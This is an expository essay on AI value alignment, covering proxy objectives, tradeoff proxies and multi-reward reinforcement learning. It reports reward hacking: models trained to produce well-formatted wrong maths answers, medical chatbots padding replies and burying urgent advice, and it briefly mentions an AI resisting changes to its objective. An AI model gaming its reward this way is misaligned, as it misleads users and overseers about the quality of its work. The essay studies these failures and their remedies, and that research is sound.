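
In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, the computer scientist Peter Eckersley argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions should not have a utility function that ranks every outcome. One of his objections is to fixed exchange rates between goods. A weighting of total and average wellbeing might seem sensible for the present population, but if technology allowed a far larger one, the total could swamp the average. He adds that more elaborate formulas, including a smooth version of the minimum, have their own form of the problem.

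Eckersley's stronger argument comes from theorems in population ethics, which show that several plausible principles can together require a cycle. For example, one principle may require A to be better than B, another B to be better than C, and a third C to be better than A. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the three. If an AI is unsure which ranking is right, its probabilities of breaking each principle must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is a third or more. More generally, he proves that in a cycle of *k* principles, at least one is broken with probability 1/*k* or higher. He also shows that an AI that may call two outcomes incomparable must do so for at least two steps in the cycle.

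These theorems have less bearing on the list of goods than they seem to, because they concern principles about whole populations. A rule can conflict with one of those principles and still divide a budget sensibly. The minimum rule gives every good a share when the measures are accurate and the costs are moderate.

Eckersley's advice on how to act is more relevant. An AI could take the option most likely to be best only if it leads by some margin, and otherwise ask for human supervision. Armstrong's robot would then ask instead of going left. The equation for uncertain weights no longer applies, because the AI doesn't average its uncertainty about which outcome is better into a single score. But the rule helps only when the AI is in real doubt. If it is 99 per cent confident that a universe of stored sentences is best, it will go ahead without asking. Eckersley conjectures that powerful AIs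 with uncertain objectives would be less inclined to disempower others.

### Does a trained AI maximize a score?

All of this assumes an AI that holds an explicit objective and searches for the plan that scores highest. It is not clear that current systems work this way. Developers train them by adjusting the numerical settings of a network so that its behaviour earns more reward. That reward is often a weighted sum, as in the language-model training that Bao and colleagues criticize. But a reward used in training need not become a goal of the trained system. A network rewarded for four goods may learn habits that served all four in training, without representing the weights or comparing every possible plan.

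Muehlhauser and Helm set this case aside from the start, saying they have in mind a future system with a utility function over states of the world, not the reinforcement learners of their day. Petersen observes that even a full record of a network's internal state does not usually show what it values. So the four premises describe one possible kind of AI, and the argument gives no reason to think that present training methods produce it. For anyone concerned with today's systems, this is a stronger objection than any of the proposed changes to the weights on the goods.

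It does less to defend the weighted sum, because optimization can enter in other ways. Arbital points out that it takes only one stage of a system's reasoning that ranks options and passes on the top one. Suppose a language model with no goal of its own writes a thousand plans, and a separate program scores them on the four-item list and carries out the winner. Together they will favour the most lopsided plan of the thousand. If the plans resemble things people ordinarily do, that plan will probably be tolerable, since the best of a thousand ordinary plans is far from the best of all physically possible ones. The danger grows as the search widens, and sensible behaviour under a narrow search is only weak evidence about what a wider search would find.

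## A model in which the AI cares about everything people value

Even if a designer puts every good into the objective and measures each one accurately, the AI can still trade the goods against each other at rates that people would reject. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies this error on its own, adapting an older model in which the objective leaves some goods out.

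### When the objective leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) describes the world by a list of *attributes*, numbers that each measure something people care about. People's utility rises with every attribute. A shared resource constraint stops the attributes from all rising together without limit, and each attribute has a lowest possible value. The AI maximizes a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes.

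Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends online content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100, so the best outcome has 5 of each, for a total utility of 20. Community well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers reward only revenue and engagement. If no attribute can fall below zero, their reward is highest with about 7.1 of each rewarded attribute and none of the other two, for a total utility of about 14.1. In the paper's plot, total utility rises at first as the system optimizes, levels off, and then falls as the system takes resources away from diversity and well-being.

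Whenever such an optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest value. Otherwise the AI could raise its score by lowering an omitted attribute a little and spending the freed resources on a rewarded one. This need not be harmful, because the omitted attributes might matter very little. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that harm is guaranteed under two conditions. First, for any level of utility, the states that satisfy the resource constraint and are at least that good do not extend forever in any direction. Second, some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Given the first condition, they prove that for any level of utility, however low, there is a threshold such that if the omitted attribute can fall below it, the optimization ends at or below that level of utility.

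Neth finds the first condition both too weak and too strong. In his example, people value happiness plus beauty, but the AI maximizes happiness alone. The constraint is 2^happiness + 2^beauty ≤ 20, and neither amount can be negative. The AI ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. People who started with 3 units of each are worse off, while people who started with 2 of each are slightly better off. The condition holds in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference. It also excludes any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, even though a proxy can do damage under such a function.

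Neth proposes a replacement based on the current state of the world. If some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's, then maximizing the proxy will eventually leave people worse off than they are now.

He also notes that a proxy can include everything a person values. Someone whose true utility is *αx* + *βy*, but who has no idea what the weights *α* and *β* are, might use *x* + *y*. The older model does not cover such a proxy, so Cross and colleagues set out to build one that does.

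### The right attributes at the wrong rates

In their model, human value is a function *U* of the attributes, and the AI maximizes another function *V* of the same attributes. Both functions are continuous and strictly increasing, so raising any one attribute alone always raises the score. Cross and colleagues call *V* a *tradeoff proxy* because *V* and *U* can rank two outcomes differently only if choosing between them means trading one attribute for another. Neither function has to be a weighted sum.

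They illustrate the idea with two attributes, *a* and *b*. People value 2*a* + *b*, but the AI maximizes *a* + 2*b*. An invented budget shows how much this difference could matter. Suppose *a* and *b* can't be negative and their sum can't exceed 1. The AI then chooses *a* = 0, *b* = 1, which is worth 1 to people, while *a* = 1, *b* = 0 would be worth 2. The AI still values *a*, and would provide more of it if that didn't reduce *b*.

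How much people lose also depends on how hard the AI optimizes. Cross and colleagues represent an optimizer by the probabilities of the outcomes it brings about. As its power grows, probability shifts towards higher-scoring outcomes. A standard version multiplies each outcome's initial probability by *e*^(*k* × score), where *k* measures optimizing power, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

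If the AI in the invented example starts by choosing at random among all outcomes within the budget, people get 1 on average. As *k* rises to about 3, their average rises to 1.11 because the AI wastes less of the budget. After that, the shift from *a* to *b* outweighs the reduction in waste. The average then falls back towards 1, the same as under random choice, as the AI's power grows without limit.

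### The worst point on the frontier

The main result about tradeoff proxies assumes a bounded feasible region, so no attribute can rise or fall forever. For any level of human value *η* below the best possible, a tradeoff proxy that holds human value at or below *η* exists if and only if some point on the Pareto frontier is worth *η* or less to people. "Holds" means that expected human value ends up at or below *η* as optimizing power grows without limit, whatever the starting probabilities and the method of optimization.

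In the invented example, the frontier is the line *a* + *b* = 1, and the points on it are worth between 1 and 2 to people. Maximizing some tradeoff proxy must therefore produce an outcome worth only 1, and maximizing *a* + 2*b* does. Maximizing a tradeoff proxy can never produce a worse outcome, although leaving the whole budget unspent would be worth 0.

One half of the proof starts from a point *s* where *V* is highest. No other feasible point can have at least as much of every attribute and more of one, because *V* would be higher there. So *s* lies on the frontier. An optimizer with unlimited power may end up at *s*, so if a proxy always holds people to *η*, its highest point must be worth *η* or less to them.

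The other half has to show that every frontier point, however unattractive, is the single best point under some strictly increasing rule. Suppose there are two attributes, and a frontier point has *a*₀ of the first and *b*₀ of the second. The points with at least *a*₀ of the first and at least *b*₀ of the second form a quadrant with the frontier point at its corner. No other point in the quadrant is feasible, because if one were, the corner point would not be on the frontier.

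The minimum of *a* − *a*₀ and *b* − *b*₀ almost works as a rule. It gives the chosen point a score of zero and every other feasible point a negative score, since each of them falls short in at least one attribute. But it isn't strictly increasing, because extra *a* doesn't raise the score when *b* − *b*₀ is the smaller difference. Cross and colleagues therefore bend the two edges of the quadrant slightly to form a single line that slopes downwards all the way. They keep the bend smaller than the gap between the quadrant and the feasible region, so the line touches the region only at the chosen point. A point's score is the amount that must be subtracted from both attributes to reach the line. Points on the line therefore score zero, and all the other feasible points, which lie below it, score less than zero. With more than two attributes, the same construction uses a surface instead of a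 line.

Even the minimum, the strictest of the rules that reward balance, can favour a corner. The minimum of *a* and *b* − 1 favours the corner *a* = 0, *b* = 1 because it treats the two attributes as balanced when *b* is larger than *a* by 1. A rule that rewards balance therefore protects people only if it defines balance correctly.

### Meals and satisfied customers

Cross and colleagues apply the theorem to an AI that runs a restaurant kitchen on a fixed ingredient budget. The AI cares about how many meals it serves and how satisfied its customers are, and it has reliable data on both. Better ingredients cost more, so it can serve a few excellent meals or many poor ones. In their diagram, the frontier is a curve between these extremes.

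The theorem applies to every point on the curve, including the far end, where the AI gives up customer satisfaction entirely to serve as many meals as possible. That point scores higher than all others under some tradeoff proxy, even though more satisfaction would always raise the score if the number of meals stayed the same. Training the AI to care about both attributes therefore doesn't guarantee a sensible compromise.

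Two attributes are not everything that people value. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, an informal post by Cross about the research, points this out in a footnote and notes that an AI with only these two concerns might fund the robbery of a wealthier restaurant. That would be a failure of the older kind, in which the objective leaves something out.

### How the feasible region limits the damage

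The damage from a given proxy depends on which combinations of attributes are possible. Suppose the limit in the invented example is *a*² + *b*² ≤ 1 instead of *a* + *b* ≤ 1, so that each additional unit of an attribute takes more resources than the last. An AI that maximizes *a* + 2*b* picks about 0.45 of *a* and 0.89 of *b*. People value this at 1.79 out of a possible 2.24, so they lose a fifth of the attainable value, compared with half under the straight-line limit. But the curved limit gives little protection against a large error in the proxy's weights. An AI that maximizes 0.01*a* + *b* picks almost nothing but *b*, an outcome people value at 1.02.

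When the attributes don't compete at all, a tradeoff proxy can't do any harm. If *a* and *b* can each reach 1 independently, the frontier is the single point where both equal 1, and every tradeoff proxy selects it.

At the opposite extreme, the AI could choose the worst feasible state. Cross and colleagues prove that this can happen, for some choice of *U* and *V*, exactly when the region contains a point from which moving to any other feasible point must raise some attribute and lower another. In their example, a tilted rhombus, people most prefer the top-left point, while the proxy favours the bottom-right one, which people like least. They consider such regions unnatural, along with those in which no tradeoff proxy does any harm. In particular, an AI that can leave its budget unspent cannot reach the worst state by maximizing a tradeoff proxy, because spending nothing would be worse.

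The guarantee that the AI will reach the frontier does little good if parts of the frontier are nearly as bad as doing nothing. Suppose that people value *a* × *b*, with the budget *a* + *b* ≤ 1 as before. An AI that maximizes *a* + 2*b* again chooses *a* = 0, *b* = 1, which is now worth 0, while an even split would have been worth 0.25.

This case technically falls outside the theorem because *a* × *b* isn't strictly increasing. When *b* is zero, adding more *a* doesn't raise the score. But adding 0.01 to each amount before multiplying makes the score strictly increasing for all affordable purchases, and the outcome hardly changes. The corner then scores about 0.01 and the even split about 0.26.

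### Nonlinear rules also need the right rates

The theorem covers every continuous, strictly increasing rule, so replacing a weighted sum with a more elaborate rule is no protection by itself. The table compares several rules for the AI when people value *a* × *b* and the budget is 1. The products in the table lead to the same purchases as weighted logarithms.

| Rule the AI maximizes | Purchase (*a*, *b*) | Worth to people (at most 0.25) |
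|---|---|---|
| 0.4*a* + 0.6*b* | 0, 1 | 0 |
| *a*^0.4 × *b*^0.6 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.24 |
| *a*^0.1 × *b*^0.9 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.09 |
| *a*^0.01 × *b*^0.99 | 0.01, 0.99 | 0.0099 |

The first two rules use the same slightly wrong weights, but people lose everything under the weighted sum and 4 per cent under the product. This is a strong practical reason to prefer the product. As the weights get worse, though, the product leads to almost the same outcome as the sum.

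Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a quantity that helps explain what makes the rates right. The *sensitivity* of an attribute is the extra utility from a little more of it, divided by the extra shared resource it uses. If the best outcome has some of every attribute, all the sensitivities are equal there, for the same reason as in the earlier example with square-root returns. A concave proxy leads to the same outcome if its sensitivities are equal at that point, at least when resource costs are constant or rising. The designer therefore only needs to know how people would trade attributes near the best outcome, not in every possible world. But finding that outcome may be as hard as finding the right weights.

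People could also correct the rates while the AI works. In one scheme that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse, people give the AI a new proxy at regular intervals. Each proxy covers only the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the AI must leave the others unchanged. Under their assumptions, which include diminishing returns, this process converges to the best outcome. Neth objects that people would have to measure the sensitivity of every attribute, and so measure true utility, which is the difficult task the proxy was meant to avoid. The scheme also fails if the AI resists having its objective changed.

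### Would training produce such a proxy?

As Cross and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem proves that bad tradeoff proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. To estimate that likelihood, they would need to know how probable each proxy is. An obvious approach is to treat simpler functions as more probable, since there is evidence that machine learning favours them. But how simple a function is depends on the programming language used to describe it, and they report that the choice of language can make a given function's probability arbitrarily large or small.

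Some of the bad proxies in their paper look contrived. In a separate result, they start from the human value function and add a very narrow spike at the state people like least. This proxy agrees closely with people almost everywhere, but it gives that state the highest score. They acknowledge that training would not naturally produce this function. A proxy with the wrong exchange rates doesn't have to be contrived, because *a* + 2*b* is just as simple as 2*a* + *b*.

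*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes one way wrong rates could arise. A designer may reward both the terminal goal, which people actually want, and an instrumental goal, which is useful only because it leads to something else. In the paper's main example, reaching the terminal goal earns a large reward, but the system must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the instrumental goal earns even a twentieth of that reward, the system gets a higher average reward by staying at the instrumental goal and never reaching the terminal one. A small mistake in one reward can therefore change the system's behaviour completely.

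The essay *But exactly how complex and fragile* questions how easily slightly wrong values lead to disaster. Its author guesses that values acquired through machine learning would be much closer to human ones than values someone tries to write down. Someone listing human values might leave out consciousness, just as someone describing a face might forget the nostrils, but a modern system's imperfect impression of a face usually still looks very much like a face. This is a good reason to doubt that a trained AI would have exchange rates as extreme as 0.01 to 1. But it is less reassuring about weighted sums, where rates of 0.4 to 0.6 were enough to send everything to one attribute.

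Guaranteeing that the AI's score is close enough to the human score for every outcome would rule out the worst proxies. Suppose the two scores never differ by more than *ε*. The AI's favourite outcome has at least as high an AI score as people's favourite does. Since each AI score is within *ε* of the human score, people lose at most 2*ε*. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* mentions a condition of this kind but expresses doubt that anyone could guarantee it in practice, because a large error at a single outcome would break it. Testing an AI on a sample of ordinary outcomes could easily miss such an error.

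*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses a different model and reaches a stronger conclusion than that such cases exist. In its model, a sufficiently capable AI that maximizes its expected proxy reward causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, even a proxy with little information can improve on the present if the AI's capabilities are limited enough. Similarly, in the invented example with *a* + 2*b*, people did best when *k* was about 3.

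## A language model rewarded for accuracy, format and length

The results on tradeoff proxies describe where an optimizer ends up if it finds the highest-scoring outcome. Training a language model may not find that outcome, because it changes the model in small steps, each based on the model's current answers, and can get stuck far from the best result. A weighted sum can then produce a model that does well on some goods and poorly on others, even when the model could have achieved all of them in full.

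### One score for each answer

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes an answer, a program or another model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that developers who care about correctness, format and safety usually combine them into a weighted sum and have to keep any one component from dominating it.

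A widely used algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and GRPO compares them with each other. An answer's *advantage* is

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

GRPO makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all the answers in a group have the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

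### Higher scores and worse mathematics

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open language model, on 10,000 mathematics problems. The model wrote eight answers to each problem, and each answer earned three rewards:

- **Accuracy:** 1 if the final answer was correct, otherwise 0.
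- **Format:** 1 if the response had a marked block of reasoning followed by a marked block with the final answer, otherwise 0.
- **Length:** 1 for up to 2,800 tokens (words or pieces of words), falling steadily to 0 at 3,000, the most the model could write.

The total reward was the sum of the accuracy, format and length rewards, weighted equally. Between steps 35 and 40 of training, the average total rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while average accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Format and length together rose from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2. By step 40, most answers were well formatted and short enough but incorrect.

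The table gives test results on MATH-500 and on problems from the harder AMC and AIME competitions. Its last row shows a remedy that changes the weights during training.

| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | MATH accuracy | AMC accuracy | AIME accuracy | Average accuracy | Average format | Average length | Average of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 86.4 | 55.3 | 26.0 | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
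| Equal weights | 72.0 | 33.8 | 6.8 | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Adaptive weights | 86.6 | 63.6 | 32.0 | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

Training with equal weights worked very well as measured by the equal-weight objective. The average of the three scores rose from 46.0 to 75.4, even though the model got worse at mathematics on every test.

### Stuck on the way to the best answer

A single answer can be correct, well formatted and short enough, and such an answer scores highest under any positive weights. This isn't a corner solution like the one in the three-goods example, where money spent on pleasure could not also buy friendship.

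The goods conflict a little on hard problems, where a long chain of reasoning may reach the token limit before the model gives its final answer. But before this training, the model scored 86.5 for length and 86.4 for accuracy on MATH, so most of its answers already fit within the limit.

Yuan and colleagues trace the failure to what they call *profile aliasing*, where answers with very different merits get the same total score. Suppose all eight answers in a group are short enough. One is correct but badly formatted, four are wrong but well formatted, and three are wrong and badly formatted. The correct answer and the four well-formatted wrong ones each score 2, and the other three each score 1. GRPO then gives each of the five answers that scored 2 the same advantage, 0.77. In total, training therefore reinforces well-formatted wrong answers four times as much as the correct one.

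Format also improves faster because the same layout works for every problem, while each problem needs its own solution. As well-formatted wrong answers become more common, correct ones become too rare to learn from. If all problems were equally hard, about 9 per cent of groups would have no correct answer at an accuracy of 0.258, and 47 per cent would have none at 0.090. The responses also became much shorter, which makes them less likely to run out of space before the final answer but leaves less room for reasoning.

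Lowering the weights on the easy rewards may not help. *LEAD* (2026), a paper on training models to reason in fewer words, analyses GRPO with rewards for correctness and length. When every answer in a group is wrong, they all get the same correctness reward, so length alone determines the advantages. The weight on length multiplies both the differences in reward and the standard deviation that GRPO divides them by, so it cancels out, and a weight of 0.01 has the same effect as a weight of 1.

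Experiments with unequal weights have had mixed results. Yuan and colleagues gave accuracy twice the weight of each of the other rewards, and average accuracy ended at 45.9, better than with equal weights but still below the starting level. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) report in *GDPO* that when one goal is much easier than the others, a model often concentrates on it regardless of the weights. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gave one of three aspects of quality three times the weight of the others. With Llama 3.1, this did not improve the favoured aspect. With the larger Qwen2.5, every unequal weighting improved the same aspect at the expense of another, whichever aspect had the extra weight.

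The result depends on the learning algorithm as well as the objective. Liu and colleagues' method, also called GDPO, calculates a separate advantage for each reward and adds them up. When Yuan and colleagues used it with the same three rewards and equal weights, average accuracy was 52.5 and the average format score was 86.2. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that does not compare answers within a group, kept MATH accuracy at 86.4, but its average format score was only 53.5.

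Equal weights with GRPO don't always do harm. They raised the MATH accuracy of DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, a much weaker model at the start, from 21% to 36%. All these figures come from single training runs, so a repeat might give different results. The AIME test has only 30 distinct problems, so Qwen's fall from 26.0% to 6.8% means it solved about six fewer.

### Weights that change during training

The remedy that Yuan and colleagues propose is still a weighted sum, but its weights change as training proceeds. It keeps a running average of each reward and gives more weight to a reward if it lags behind the others, varies a lot from answer to answer, or has stopped improving. In the mathematics experiment, the weight on each reward is proportional to the product of three factors:

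- **Shortfall:** softplus(5 × (average of all the rewards − average of this reward))
- **Volatility:** 1 + (standard deviation of this reward / its average)
- **Progress:** softplus(−5 × recent change in this reward)

Here softplus(*z*) = ln(1 + *e*^*z*), a smooth function that is close to zero when *z* is very negative and close to *z* when *z* is large. The method then rescales the weights so that they average 1.

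Suppose the running averages had matched the values at step 40, which were 0.09 for accuracy and about 0.94 for both format and length. The shortfall factor alone would give accuracy a weight of 2.6 and the other two rewards 0.2 each. A wrong answer with the right format and length would then score 0.4 out of 3 instead of 2, and a correct answer with the right length but bad formatting would score 2.8.

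With these adaptive weights, Qwen's average accuracy was 60.7, compared with 55.9 before training and 37.5 with equal weights. Nearly all the gain over the starting model came from the competition problems, since MATH accuracy rose by only 0.2. Format and length scores ended about 25 points lower than with equal weights, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to hard problems that need long reasoning. This made the average of all three scores lower, so someone who valued them equally would prefer the equal-weights model even though it is worse at mathematics. The adaptive weights are better only if accuracy matters more than the other two scores. It surely does here, but the equal weights didn't reflect that. On DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, the three scores conflicted little. Average accuracy was 18.6 with adaptive weights and 15.9 with equal ones, and the other two scores hardly differed.

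The same problem appeared when Yuan and colleagues trained models to answer questions with citations. In one case the model cited the right document, which identified the person in question as Rob Davies, but its answer described a government department without naming him. On ELI5, a set of long-form questions, equal weights raised Llama 3.1's citation score from 38.9 to 71.7 while correctness fell from 21.7 to 14.8. Adaptive weights raised the two scores to 77.0 and 65.3. Adaptive weights made little difference when the rewards were helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which tend to improve together. For those rewards, Qwen's overall score was 78.9 with equal weights and 79.5 with adaptive ones.

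Adaptive weights have limits. An earlier method that simply gives more weight to low-scoring rewards reached an average accuracy of only 43.5 on the mathematics tests with Qwen. In a group with no correct answers, raising the weight on accuracy changes nothing, because accuracy is zero for every answer. The weights therefore have to shift while the model still gets some problems right.

Liu and colleagues discuss a stricter rule, under which an easy reward counts only if a harder one reaches a set threshold. If format and length counted only for correct answers, a wrong answer would score zero regardless of its format or length. They found that the stricter rule improved performance on the prioritized goal more than a heavier weight did. But a model that rarely solves a problem would also rarely be rewarded for good format.

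### Limiting how much each reward can add

The three rewards in the mathematics experiment could not exceed 1, but developers often use rewards with no upper limit. One example is the score from a *reward model*, a network that learns from human comparisons to predict which of two answers people would prefer. An answer with an extremely high score may be extremely good, or it may exploit a flaw in the reward model.

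Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, replace each raw reward *r* with

*u* = ln σ(*r* − *r*_ref), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)).

Here *r*_ref is the score of a reference answer that is good enough. In the standard model of human comparisons, σ(*r* − *r*_ref) is the probability that people prefer the new answer to the reference. Its logarithm cannot exceed zero. Below the reference, *u* rises almost as fast as *r*, and above it *u* soon levels off.

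This greatly reduces the effect of an inflated reward. If one reward rises from 5 points above its reference to 50, the raw sum increases by 45, enough to outweigh a serious failure on another reward, but the transformed sum increases by less than 0.01. If another reward falls from its reference to 2 points below it, the transformed sum drops by 1.4.

Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the rule also rewards balance. Wang and colleagues compare an answer that beats the reference 90 per cent of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness with one that does so 45 per cent of the time on one and 99 per cent on the other. Both answers have the same total raw reward, but the products of the probabilities are 0.81 and about 0.45, so the balanced answer scores higher. Multiplying is correct only if people's judgements of the two qualities are independent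 for any given answer.

The transformation has an effect even with only one reward. It does not change which answer ranks highest, but training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, so the size of each gain also matters. Suppose one answer beats the reference 99 per cent of the time and another does so 99.9 per cent of the time. At a typical penalty setting, training on the raw reward multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by about 10, compared with 1.01 for the transformed reward.

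In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the transformed rewards did better than raw ones at every distance from the original model, both for single rewards and for helpfulness and harmlessness combined. The models also wrote lists and told people to consult a professional less often, two habits that the reward models overrated. For the combined rewards, a larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons scored the results, so it may share some of the errors it was meant to detect.

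Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use σ(*r* − *r*_ref) without the logarithm, which keeps the reward between 0 and 1. They trained Gemma2-2B, another small language model, using PPO. Because they used a single reward model, their results concern gaming and not balance. A separate language model compared each trained model's answers with those of the model before this training. After adjusting for length, the model trained on raw rewards won 0.1 per cent of the comparisons, the one trained on the bounded reward won 70.8 per cent, and the one trained with Wang and colleagues' formula won 47.6 per cent.

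Fu and colleagues also tried limiting rewards to within one standard deviation of their running average. The model trained this way won none of the comparisons, probably because the limit could rise with the average as the model exploited the reward model.

The benefit of the bounded reward was smaller under GRPO. With Llama 3.1, the win rate under raw rewards fell from about 68 to 52 per cent during training, while under the bounded reward it ended near 62. With Qwen3-4B, raw rewards did slightly better, at 84 per cent against 81. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does little to improve a model's best performance during training. Its main advantage is that it delays the decline, which gives developers more time to stop training.

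Bounding the rewards would not have prevented the failure in mathematics, because each reward was already capped at 1. A wrong answer could still earn the maximum for both format and length.

### Taking the lowest of several scores

Several reward models can also score the same quality. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five and used the lowest of their scores as the reward. This applies the minimum rule to five measures of one good instead of to five goods, with the aim of improving the measure itself. An answer that four of the models score too highly gains nothing if the fifth scores it correctly.

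Coste and colleagues used a much larger reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. When the language model wrote many answers and the ensemble picked one, judging each answer by the lowest score any ensemble member gave it prevented the usual decline in true quality under heavy optimization. When they trained the language model with PPO, they also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

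The method fails if all the reward models make the same mistake, because even the lowest score is then too high. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found several such mistakes using data from real human preferences. When they trained a language model to be helpful using the average score of five reward models, the share of its answers that were lists rose to about 50 per cent, compared with 8 per cent of both the answers people had preferred and those they had rejected. Summaries doubled in length when the model was trained for quality, and lost many of their numbers when it was trained for factual accuracy. In each case, every reward model in the ensemble favoured the change.

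Ensembles still helped overall. When an ensemble of reward models trained from scratch on different samples of text picked the best of many summaries, its choices beat the original model's 90 per cent of the time, compared with 85.3 per cent for a single reward model. Reward models that shared their initial training made more similar errors, and an ensemble of them reached 87.3 per cent. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried using the lowest score in the ensemble, which did slightly worse overall than the other ways of combining scores.

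*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging reward models reduces gaming by bringing the proxy closer to the true reward. But *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that extra judges add less information when their errors are correlated. For example, if every judge's error has a variance of 1 and the correlation between any two judges' errors is 0.5, the variance of the average error is 0.6 with five judges and 0.505 with a hundred. It stays above 0.5 however many judges are added.

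Using judges from different developers may not be enough either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on school mathematics problems, with a reward based on how confidently four language models from different developers judged each solution to be correct. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the judges' average score kept rising. The experiment didn't test using the lowest score as the reward, which would have helped only if at least one judge had given the wrong solutions low scores.

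*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a system against the worst reward function that is still correlated with the proxy to a chosen degree, rather than relying on a handful of judges. This could guard against an error that every available judge shares, but the pessimism needs limits. If the unknown reward could be arbitrarily bad in any situation the data do not cover, the worst case would be equally bad for every policy that ever enters such a situation, and would give no reason to choose between them.

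## A medical chatbot graded by checklist

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but most questions that people ask a chatbot have no answer of that kind. Developers often grade the replies with a checklist instead, called a *rubric*. For each question, the rubric lists what a good reply should do and gives every item a weight. A second language model, the judge, reads the reply and decides which criteria it meets. The reward is usually

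(*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*s*ₘ) / (sum of the positive weights),

where *s* is 1 for a criterion that the reply meets and 0 for one that it doesn't. Some criteria describe behaviour to avoid and have negative weights. If the total falls below zero, it counts as zero.

The checklist score is a weighted sum like those in earlier sections, but it often has about thirty terms. One rubric in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) has 32 criteria for responding to a user who has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Listing concrete warning signs that need urgent care has a weight of 10, and repeating the user's statement that the pain followed a car accident has a weight of 8.

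### Higher coverage and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used rewards of this kind to train the small model Qwen3-4B on medical questions, using GRPO with three random seeds. It then tested the models in two ways on HealthBench, a public set of health conversations with physician-written criteria. *Coverage* is the score on a detailed checklist for each case, similar to those used in training. *Appropriateness* is the score on separate criteria that were not used in training. These measure whether the reply gets the important decision right for this user, such as whether it states clearly that the user needs emergency care.

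Training raised the small model's coverage score from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100 but lowered its appropriateness score from 54.1 to 26.0. Appropriateness also fell for the larger Qwen3-8B, from 62.5 to 29.5. When the researchers retrained the small model and tested it every 50 steps, most of the decline came in the first 50 of 300 steps, when appropriateness dropped from 55.8 to 35.9.

The average reply also grew from 3,000 characters to 11,700. The trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One criterion requires the reply to recommend care with enough urgency, without alarming the parent or burying the advice in a long text. The other requires it to find out the details that determine whether the baby needs emergency care, or to explain what to do in each likely situation. In a different case, the instruction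 to call 911 came after more than 2,000 characters of other material.

The physicians' criteria aren't the only evidence of the decline. Two other language models compared replies from the trained and untrained models, and were given neither a checklist nor labels showing which model wrote which reply. Among pairs where each model's choice was consistent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's reply 65.7 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6-luna 93.6 per cent.

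### Why easy criteria win

The expected reward is the sum of each criterion's weight times the probability of meeting it. Judging correctly how urgently a patient needs care takes clinical reasoning that a small model often lacks, while a reminder to drink fluids fits into almost any reply. If the two criteria have equal weights, meeting either one earns the same reward, so training favours the one that is easier to learn.

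Each criterion counts only once, so the model cannot put everything into a single item, as the optimizer in the three-goods example put everything into pleasure. The checklist works more like a weighted sum with a ceiling on each good. An optimizer then pursues the goods in order of weight per unit of effort, so it meets the easy criteria first and reaches the difficult medical decision late. Adding more items carried little penalty in this experiment, because a reply could reach 4,096 tokens before its length reduced the reward.

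Before training the model, the researchers tested for this incentive by editing its answers to 300 clinical cases in several ways and measuring how the reward changed. Naming a concrete item from the checklist without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on a scale of 100. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test changed it by only 0.3, since no criterion forbade the test. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase raised it. If these effects add up, a reply that drops the key advice and names one more item gains 6.4 points.

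### Counting criteria in groups

The next step was to change the aggregation rule without changing a word of the criteria. The researchers divided each checklist into between two and five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. A group has the combined weight of its criteria, and it counts only if the reply meets all of them. If *W* is the weight of a group, the reward is

(sum of *W* over the groups where every criterion holds) / (sum of *W* over all groups).

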